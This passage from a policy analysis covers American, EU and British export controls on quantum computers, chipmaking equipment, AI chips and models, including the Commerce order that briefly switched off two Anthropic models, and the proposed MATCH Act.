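1. BIS gives most of the items new classification numbers in a "900 series", which separates them from items that a multilateral regime has agreed to control. It then requires a licence for exports to every country.
2. BIS compares its technical thresholds for each item with those in other countries' laws.
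3. BIS publishes a table of the countries with equivalent controls on each item. American companies can export the item to those countries without applying for a licence, and buyers there can re-export it to one another.

When another country adopts an equivalent control, BIS adds that country to the table. For countries not in the table, BIS presumes that it will approve exports to a group of close partners and deny exports to countries of national security concern or under an American arms embargo, including China. It decides the rest case by case.

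Suppose an American company makes a quantum computer in the new category 4A906 and a separately controlled cooling system for it. Country P, a close partner, has adopted an equivalent control on the computer but not the cooling system. Country Q, also a close partner, has adopted neither control, and country R belongs to none of the groups.

| Destination | Quantum computer | Cooling system |
|---|---|---|
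| Country P | No application needed | Application, with approval presumed |
| Country Q | Application, with approval presumed | Application, with approval presumed |
| Country R | Application, decided case by case | Application, decided case by case |
| China | Application, with denial presumed | Application, with denial presumed |

The customer in P could later send the computer to another country in the table for quantum computers without asking BIS. To resell it to China, the customer would need an American licence, and P's own control would apply as well. The United States can stop checking each sale to P because P's customs officers now have legal grounds to keep the computer from leaving.

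The exception gives other governments a fairly weak incentive to adopt controls, because Country Q's laboratories would probably get the computer anyway, after some delay and paperwork. The threat of the foreign direct product rule is a stronger incentive, because the rule can block sales by an ally's own companies. CSIS expects that Washington may return to such measures if partners do not adopt equivalent controls.

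In late 2024, CSIS counted eleven countries in the table: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. Not every country qualified for each of the table's 24 technologies. South Korea and Taiwan did not appear, although both are essential to the production of AI chips. Their absence meant that BIS had not recognised any equivalent Korean or Taiwanese controls, but neither faced a ban on buying these items from the United States.

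American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. Applying this rule strictly would have disrupted quantum laboratories, which employ many foreign scientists. BIS therefore let companies share the newly controlled quantum technology with employees from countries such as China, provided the companies report on it every year, though they probably could not send the same technology to China. BIS also asked the public what would happen if it withdrew this permission.

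### From national lists to a common EU list

Separate national lists cause a particular problem in the EU, because goods move freely between its members. Suppose Spain controls exports of a quantum computer and a neighbouring member does not. A Spanish company could sell the computer to a dealer in the neighbouring country, who could then export it to China without a licence. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, described this loophole in 2024 when he called for "one set of uniform EU controls".

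The EU regulation offers a partial remedy. Members report their national lists to the Commission, which publishes them, and Article 10 lets any other member require a licence for an item on a published list. The Commission first published Spain's list in October 2023 and issued its latest compilation in July 2026. A government can therefore copy another member's control quickly without drafting its own, but this is optional, and the loophole stays open if even one member declines.

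In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission looked for a way to control such items across the EU. The EU's common list had followed the multilateral regimes, so an item that Russia vetoed in Vienna stayed off the EU list too. According to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, the white paper suggested using Article 17, which lets the Commission amend the list to match commitments that members have accepted in the regimes.

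In 2025, the European Commission adopted controls that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not. On 23 May, the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The Commission approved the new list on 8 September, and Parliament and the Council of member governments then had two months to object. The list took effect on 15 November.

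The updated EU dual-use control list was the first to include items that the multilateral regimes had not agreed to control, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. These items are numbered in a separate "500 series". The additions included quantum computers and the cooling systems they need, advanced computing chips, and equipment for deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. Britain adopted similar entries on 16 December 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

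The Commission did the same again in 2026 with its latest update, which combines decisions that three regimes took in 2025 with additional commitments by EU members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update took effect on 20 November. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from AEB, which sells export control software, describes the main additions. Those under the 500-series entry for chipmaking include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography and masks, and for cleaning single wafers. The update also covers more types of chips.

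### Who decides what the EU controls?

The common list also raises the question of how much authority the EU should have over export controls. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which also decide on licences and enforce the controls. When ministers discussed the white paper in May 2024, they considered a law that would let the EU add items temporarily, but the Council asked only for "further analysis".

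Article 17 avoided the need for a new law, but the Commission had to read it broadly. The article refers to commitments that governments have accepted "as members of" the regimes. Most readers would take this to mean decisions that a regime has adopted. In the memorandum to its draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the Commission argued that the phrase also covers commitments that members have made but Wassenaar has not yet added to its list. The Commission blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the regimes agreed in 2024.

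The Commission's reading is defensible because every member state had agreed to the commitments. It would be much harder to defend if one had refused. In practice, the EU has avoided Russia's veto by relying on the consent of its own 27 governments, any of which could hold up a future addition. These governments share more interests with one another than with Russia, but a control that seriously threatened one member's main exporter could still fail.

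The arrangement gives supporters of a common list uniform controls, which also keep a country like the Netherlands from being the only target of Chinese retaliation. Governments that want to protect their powers still decide what enters the list and rule on each licence, and Article 9 still lets them adopt further controls on their own.

Industry groups disagree about the next step. CSIS reports that the German engineering association VDMA wanted Wassenaar's members to apply the controls they had discussed regardless of Russian vetoes. Two Swedish groups wanted a separate EU regime. Digital Europe, which represents technology companies, supported a forum for political coordination and asked the EU to work with Washington to avoid unilateral restrictions.

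The European Commission's power to amend the list originally ran for five years from 9 September 2021. In July 2026, the Commission asked for a five-year extension in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which records seven uses of the power. It announced the 2026 list a few days after the original period ended, so it evidently considers the power extended. It has also opened a public consultation on how well the whole regulation works, which could lead to clearer rules on items that Russia has blocked.

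### Fast for one country, slower for a group

A willing government can act quickly. Most of BIS's September 2024 rule took effect the day BIS published it, whereas a new Wassenaar entry can take up to three years. Each government also decides what to control and answers to its own voters and courts, which avoids the dispute over American authority that the foreign direct product rule provokes.

The method is much slower when it has to cover a whole group of countries. Spain controlled quantum computing in May 2023, but the EU-wide control took effect only in November 2025. Japan began controlling certain wafer-cleaning machines in July 2023, and the EU added single-wafer cleaning equipment to its common list in November 2026. The Japanese and EU entries may not cover exactly the same machines, but a gap of more than three years gives buyers plenty of time to stockpile.

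National lists also differ in scope and wording, so in the American table a country may qualify for one item and not for another. Even an item that both control may have a 500-series number in Europe and a 900-series number in the United States.

Small companies find these differences hardest to manage. A large toolmaker can pay specialists to follow every list, but a small firm that makes cooling parts for quantum computers has to check its own country's rules, EU updates and, if it uses American parts, the American table. This work costs about as much for ten sales as for a thousand. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU has warned that smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules. The common EU list should help, because one set of entries now covers many of these items in all 27 countries.

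The method also reaches fewer countries than Wassenaar's lists do. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. Many countries outside Wassenaar copy its lists, but they have less reason to follow a control that appears only in some members' national laws.

The most serious weakness is that no body coordinates licensing decisions across the group. To qualify for the American exception, a country needs equivalent technical thresholds, but BIS's published test does not cover how often that country approves sales to China. Suppose an American and a French company make the same controlled instrument, and a Chinese laboratory wants one. BIS would review the American company's application with a presumption of denial. If French officials approved the sale, the French company could supply the laboratory instead,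 even though both governments control the instrument. CoCom's members could have vetoed such a sale. Wassenaar's members report certain refusals to one another, but only for items on Wassenaar's own lists, which do not include these instruments.

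## American controls on AI chips and models, and their effect on allies

The US government needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China. It has more freedom with AI chips and models, because American companies design most of the chips and build the strongest models. In 2025 and 2026, without giving allies a vote, it tried to ration AI chips worldwide, let Nvidia sell better chips to China, and cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's AI models.

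### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. Earlier controls had covered chips going to China and a few dozen other countries. The framework required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, but relaxed that requirement for some countries.

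| Group | Examples | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany, the Netherlands | No licence application for buyers based and headquartered in the group |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland | Licence, with a cap on each country's total |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Licence, with denial presumed |

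The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of raw computing power, for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.

Large data-centre operators could apply for approval to exceed the usual limits. According to JD Supra, companies headquartered in the favoured countries could seek a "universal" approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed group, while others could seek only a "national" one. A company with universal approval had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in the favoured countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them.

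The framework put ten European Union members in the favoured group: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, faced the cap. A German cloud company could have bought chips freely for Frankfurt but not for Warsaw, even though goods normally move between the two cities without export checks. In 2022, by contrast, BIS had exempted all 27 members from its Russia rules.

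BIS also added model weights to its control list for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The new entry covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

Most of the new requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Industry, partners and allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting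 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Because BIS never enforced the caps, nobody knows whether they would have reduced smuggling to China or pushed countries in the middle group towards Chinese suppliers. The withdrawal shows that rationing a product can be politically difficult even for a country that controls its supply. American companies that would have lost sales and governments that would have lost chips both had an interest in defeating the rule.

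### What replaced it

The framework formally remained in effect for 18 months, but the government did not enforce it. The Trump administration turned to promoting exports, with a programme to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad. In early 2026 it drafted a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that the draft would have required some foreign buyers to invest in the United States. In a statement quoted by The Edge Singapore, the Commerce Department had already promised not to return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous".

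BIS rescinded most of the framework, including the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so those that TSMC makes in Taiwan remain under American control wherever they are shipped.

The same rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. If a Norwegian data centre rents 900 H200s to a Chinese company, for example, its supplier needs an American licence to send it more. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

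BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Buyers with an American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale. A Japanese-owned data centre in Malaysia therefore needs a licence to buy chips that an American-owned one can buy without it.

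This approach is much narrower than the Biden framework and no longer divides the EU. But BIS again decided alone which countries are risky, and the rule favours American cloud companies over allied ones in the five countries BIS named. The rule is already in force, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The US government has repeatedly changed its policy on which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, But AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* noted the April 2025 restriction on the H20, which lasted until August. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

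The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January through the case-by-case review described earlier. The review covers chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 but not its successor, the B200. To protect American buyers, the conditions in the Federal Register require an exporter to show that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. The exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

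Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, despite a growing number of licensed buyers. The first shipments, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August and also needed Chinese import licences. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

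Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

#### Do these sales undercut requests to allies?

Critics argue that Washington cannot easily ask allies to give up sales for security while it approves sales of its own. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, complained in June 2026 that the administration wanted to export advanced chips to China while barring Britain from America's best models (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Similarly, the Netherlands is supposed to restrict ASML's sales of chipmaking machines so that China cannot make good AI chips, yet Nvidia could sell China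 better chips than Huawei can make in large numbers.

The administration replies that sales preserve American influence and market share. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough chips to keep them dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". On this view, Nvidia's sales take customers from Huawei and leave it with less money for research.

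Selling China chips while denying it the machines to make its own is a consistent policy, because China would then depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. But Dutch and Japanese companies lose machine sales under this policy, while an American company gains chip sales and the US government takes a quarter of the revenue. An ally could reasonably ask why its companies should lose sales for a policy that earns money for Washington.

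The market-share argument also depends on Beijing. The United States can block sales on its own, but it can make China dependent on American chips only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy them. Beijing has limited imports and favoured domestic chips, so although the $2.4 billion quarter shows that Chinese companies wanted the H200, they could not buy as many as American licences allowed.

It is uncertain how much the sales have hurt American diplomacy, because allied governments had other reasons to resist pressure over chipmaking equipment before the H200 decision. Still, frequent changes in American policy make it risky for allies to follow Washington. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, who had refused to spend 12 months in talks with allies, pressed his staff in 2026 to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

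The main American rules in early December 2026 are as follows. The guidance on Chinese companies' foreign units comes from Holland & Knight (2026).

| Export | Rule |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips to China or Macau | Licence, decided case by case with conditions |
| More powerful AI chips to China or Macau | Licence, with denial presumed |
| Advanced AI chips to foreign units of Chinese companies | Licence |
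| Advanced AI chips to a data centre that rents over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence, wherever the centre is |
| Advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence, unless the buyer has an American headquarters |
| Advanced AI chips to most allied countries | Generally no licence |
| Model weights | No entry on the control list |

### The order that switched off two models

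On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

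Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

#### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick cited two powers: to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and to stop items reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

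Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The order applied equally to Canadian and Chinese nationals, whatever their occupation, although the military intelligence power concerns particular countries.

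The claim that access is an export is the most doubtful part. A user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on many such answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because BIS does not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct that code. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the legal framework at least plausible but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software. On 23 June, a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

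#### Was the danger real?

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government feared that foreign military intelligence services could exploit the model. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the ability that prompted the order was already available abroad, and the ban denied adversaries very little. According to Anthropic, however, no rival matched the full abilities of Mythos 5 at the time.

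Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence. Besides Amazon's report, another reason for concern was that a British government team said it had made "substantial progress" towards a general way around the safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). But even if the danger was serious, nationality was a poor way to sort users. The order was aimed only at foreigners, although an American criminal posed more risk than a British hospital.

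#### How access returned

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A British engineer at a listed American company could therefore use the model again, but a British power company could not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

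The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, faster reports of attempts to get around safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

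Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through the interdepartmental review that licence applications often receive, and that the law did not require it to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said BIS still had "tools at our disposal" to limit other models. Allies therefore regained access without any assurance that they would keep it.

### What allies said and did

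European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier objected to the order, telling Euronews (2026) that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed reliance on too few suppliers and said "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

Politicians outside government used stronger language. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Bracy reports both remarks in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

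The order strengthened the case for policies that already existed, but there is little sign that it led governments to adopt new ones. The Commission's package for technological independence, which covers chips, cloud computing and AI, came out in early June, before the order, as did Canada's national AI strategy. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier, and that a German agency had made a similar change. Those decisions concerned data analysis, not Anthropic's models, and may have been in preparation for months.

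Replacing American models would be hard. European AI companies have fallen behind, and Europe lacks enough large data centres and electricity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Chinese models with published weights are an alternative, and no government can switch off a copy that a company already runs. Nearly 80 security specialists wrote to Washington that these models were only months behind the best American ones. An ally that fears being cut off might accept their slightly worse performance, and the United States would then lose influence that its chip sales are supposed to protect.

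Some Europeans think the talk of a "kill switch" goes too far. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been misguided but was not a deliberate move against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Washington also cut off the foreign colleagues of American users and seems not to have expected a worldwide shutdown to last. But the 18 days without service matter more than the motive to a hospital deciding which model to rely on.

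### Could a shared control list cover an online model?

Export control lists work best for things that a company can describe and send. Model weights fit fairly well because they are files. Governments could list the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, as the Biden framework did, though they would have to revise that threshold as methods improve. But listing weights would not restrict who uses a model online, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

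A model's answers are harder to put on a control list. Existing lists cover technology needed to make or use controlled items, so Rozenshtein thinks an answer that helped a foreigner build a cyber weapon might be covered. A company cannot apply for a licence for each of the millions of answers its model gives a day, so it would have to use filters. Governments would then need to agree on how well those filters must work, which is closer to setting a safety standard than to adding an item to a list.

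Export controls are hardest to apply to remote use of a running model. The United States has not settled whether its law covers such use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to add that power, which suggests that many members thought the Bureau of Industry and Security lacked it. Other governments would also have to treat a service as an export, and the allies that CSIS surveyed interpret their laws on services much more narrowly than the United States does.

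Wassenaar is also far too slow for a problem like the one in June, which Anthropic fixed in less than three weeks. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead add the technical features that worry it to a temporary category of its control list. Allies could then copy the entry into their national lists, as they did for quantum computers.

Governments can also control an online service through the chips that run it, as BIS did in November. Chips are physical goods, and several allies already include them on their export control lists. To copy the American rule, however, allies would need to base licences on who rents the chips after delivery, and most have little power to do that for civilian uses.

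None of these methods would by itself protect an ally from another sudden American order. Allies would need an exemption like the one BIS gave 32 countries in its 2022 Russia rules. The June order exempted no country.

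## The MATCH Act and alignment by deadline

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set a deadline for allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If an ally missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's machines, parts and repair work. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. Republican senators Pete Ricketts and James Risch and Democratic senators Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer introduced a separate version on 13 April. By 9 December, congressional negotiators had put the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had held a final vote on that bill.

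### The timetable

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) makes BIS and the State Department responsible for the following steps:

1. They start negotiating with allied supplier countries as soon as the bill becomes law.
2. By day 60, they give Congress a list of the equipment and factories that the bill covers.
3. By day 90, they brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might win allies over.
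4. By day 150, they certify for each ally either that it has matching controls or that diplomacy has failed. The Commerce Department also tightens its controls on American equipment by then.
5. Commerce extends American controls to every ally with which diplomacy has failed.

To pass, an ally must refuse licences to sell or service the listed equipment anywhere in China, and licences to send almost anything to the listed factories. Other policies count if they have "the same practical effect".

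The agencies can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy departments agree. The agencies must also certify that the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling, which undermined the 2023 deal. If the Senate version became law on 1 January 2027, allies would have until 31 May, or 29 August with the extension.

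Commerce could control an ally's machines directly, through rules like the foreign direct product rule. It could also control them indirectly through their parts, for example by letting ASML buy an American-made light source only for machines that will not go to SMIC. The indirect method avoids claiming authority over a finished Dutch machine, though ASML would lose the sale to SMIC either way.

Once an ally adopts matching controls, Commerce can choose to lift the American controls on that ally's goods. If the agencies later find that the ally has materially weakened its controls, Commerce must restore the American ones within 60 days.

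### Which machines and factories it covers

The bill would let the United States control foreign products that contain any American content or a chip that officials presume was made with American technology. As under the December 2024 rules, few toolmakers could avoid the controls by removing American parts.

The equipment list would include any machine or component that China and three other countries of concern (Russia, Iran and North Korea) do not make in sufficient volume and at comparable quality. In the Senate version, sufficient volume means enough to meet 75% of those countries' demand. Comparable quality means that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use the Chinese machine as the market leader's. This is a demanding test of foreign availability. For example, if Chinese companies could supply 80% of the etching machines that Chinese factories want, but TSMC would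 still choose an American or Japanese one, the United States would keep the machine on its list.

The MATCH Act would automatically put some equipment on the list, including every immersion DUV lithography machine. That would end the distinction between newer and older immersion models that let ASML sell many NXT:1980i machines to China after 2023.

The countrywide ban exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate. Samsung and SK Hynix could keep equipping their Chinese plants, but a new plant would not qualify, and an existing one would lose the exemption if a Chinese company bought it.

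The list of factories covers Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and every plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, even plants that make only ordinary chips. BIS's current controls depend partly on what a plant makes. Broadband Breakfast reports that supporters of the bill say Chinese firms exploit this by buying tools for older factories and moving the tools to advanced ones. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

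Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment are on the factory list too, so a company like Naura would lose access to foreign parts as well as finished machines. The Senate version also includes companies that have a joint research agreement with a listed firm, which, read literally, could cover a factory in Europe.

### The House version and its April rewrite

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) was similar to the Senate bill when Baumgartner introduced it. He then offered a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a committee vote on 22 April.

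| | Senate bill | House bill, 2 April | House rewrite, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and factories | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences to sell | Refused | Refused | Presumption of denial |
| Licences to service listed factories | Refused | Refused | Required, with no clear policy of refusal |
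| Huawei and Hua Hong listed by name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

The versions also differ in what triggers the American controls. In the Senate bill, officials must first certify that diplomacy with a particular ally has failed and that more delay would harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could delay certifying this, though it would miss a legal deadline. In both House texts, the controls take effect unless officials certify that every ally has complied. If one country failed to comply, all servicing at the listed factories would require an American licence, even when done by engineers from countries that had complied.

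After complaints from industry, the rewrite dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep patterns at very low temperatures. That concession was partly cosmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*, because existing rules already kept those tools from Chinese chipmakers. TrendForce noted that the rewrite kept the countrywide restriction on immersion DUV machines. The rewrite also leaves out Huawei's name, but any Huawei plant that makes advanced chips would still be on the list.

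The change to servicing could be much larger. Officials could approve some repairs, but the text requires them to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase could mean the presumption of denial that applies to sales, or simply equal treatment of American and allied companies.

The rewrite is tougher in other ways. It expressly suggests removing the exemptions that BIS gave allied toolmakers in December 2024. It also directs officials to restore American controls if an ally weakens its own through lax licensing, a check that parallel national lists lack.

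Negotiators completed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports that the bill contains the MATCH Act and would press allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese chip factories. The summary does not give the deadline or licensing policy the negotiators chose, so the April texts may differ from what Congress will vote on.

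### Could allies comply in time?

After the American rule of 7 October 2022, Japan took 289 days to bring its own controls into force and the Netherlands took 329, both much longer than 150 days. Both would have missed the Senate bill's deadline even if it were extended to 240 days, while Japan would just have met the House rewrite's extended deadline of 300 days. Governments might move faster now because they have already written control lists and negotiated over most of these machines, but the bill would require much more of them than the 2023 deal did.

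The Netherlands would find the factory list hardest to match, because it generally needs EU sanctions to block exports of unlisted goods to a named company. It would have to rely on the clause about practical effect, perhaps by listing many more machines and parts and refusing licences for the factories on the American list. The Dutch government would therefore have to choose by the deadline between stretching its law and letting Washington decide.

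American officials would also struggle, because BIS would have to compile the lists, negotiate with several governments and write complicated regulations within a few months. It has lost many of the experts who handled the earlier talks. The bill can order officials to prioritise diplomacy, but it does not provide any more staff to conduct the negotiations.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that negotiation has been given enough time. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Ricketts called American controls a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that China evades through front companies, and complained that allied controls are even weaker. The record supports him on both points, although a large share of the sales also happened because Washington was slow to list Chinese buyers.

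A deadline could also help allies who want tighter controls but do not trust one another to adopt them. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes this as a coordination problem, because no government wants to be the first to cut its companies off from China. A common date would reassure them that competitors will face limits too. The threat of American controls addresses a different problem, which is that an ally may prefer to keep selling even if the others stop.

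One encouraging precedent is that the Dutch government put two older ASML models under its own export controls after BIS began requiring American licences for them. The MATCH Act would apply the same pressure on a much larger scale. But the earlier case covered only two models, and the Dutch government could take back the licensing decisions without adopting a total ban.

Another motive is fairness to American toolmakers, which cannot service machines in advanced Chinese plants while ASML and Tokyo Electron can, as ChinaTalk points out. The complaint is stronger against Tokyo Electron than against ASML, which mostly does not compete with the American firms. The House rewrite reflects this concern by stating that it does not direct officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice.

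The ban on servicing is probably the most powerful part of the bill, because it would affect machines that China has already bought. It is uncertain how soon those machines would fail, because no country has tested such a ban on a modern chip industry.

The MATCH Act would also take decisions away from an administration that has often changed its mind, an effect that Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* emphasises. This has one advantage for allies, because a president cannot trade away a statute in a deal with Beijing as easily as the H20 restriction. But it would also make it harder for American negotiators to offer allies a compromise.

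### The objections

The main Dutch complaint is about sovereignty. Quell reports that foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament the restrictions go "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. His claim that they go too far is a political judgement. Under the Act, allies could choose how to restrict the sales but not whether to restrict them, and a government that values control over its own licences will object even if it agrees with the aim.

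Sjoerdsma's second claim is close to what the text allows. China makes hardly any lithography machines comparable to ASML's, so officials could put almost all of ASML's range on the equipment list. ASML could then sell only to existing foreign-owned plants in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, nearly all of what the company earns in China.

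ASML could survive that loss. Based on its forecast for 2026, ASML would take in about €35 billion even without any Chinese sales, more than its total for 2025. This weakens the argument Dutch members of parliament made in a letter to American lawmakers that the bill would damage the West's technological lead. ASML would have less money for research, but sales to its other customers are growing fast enough to pay for much of it. Tokyo Electron, which relied more heavily on China in 2024, might suffer more.

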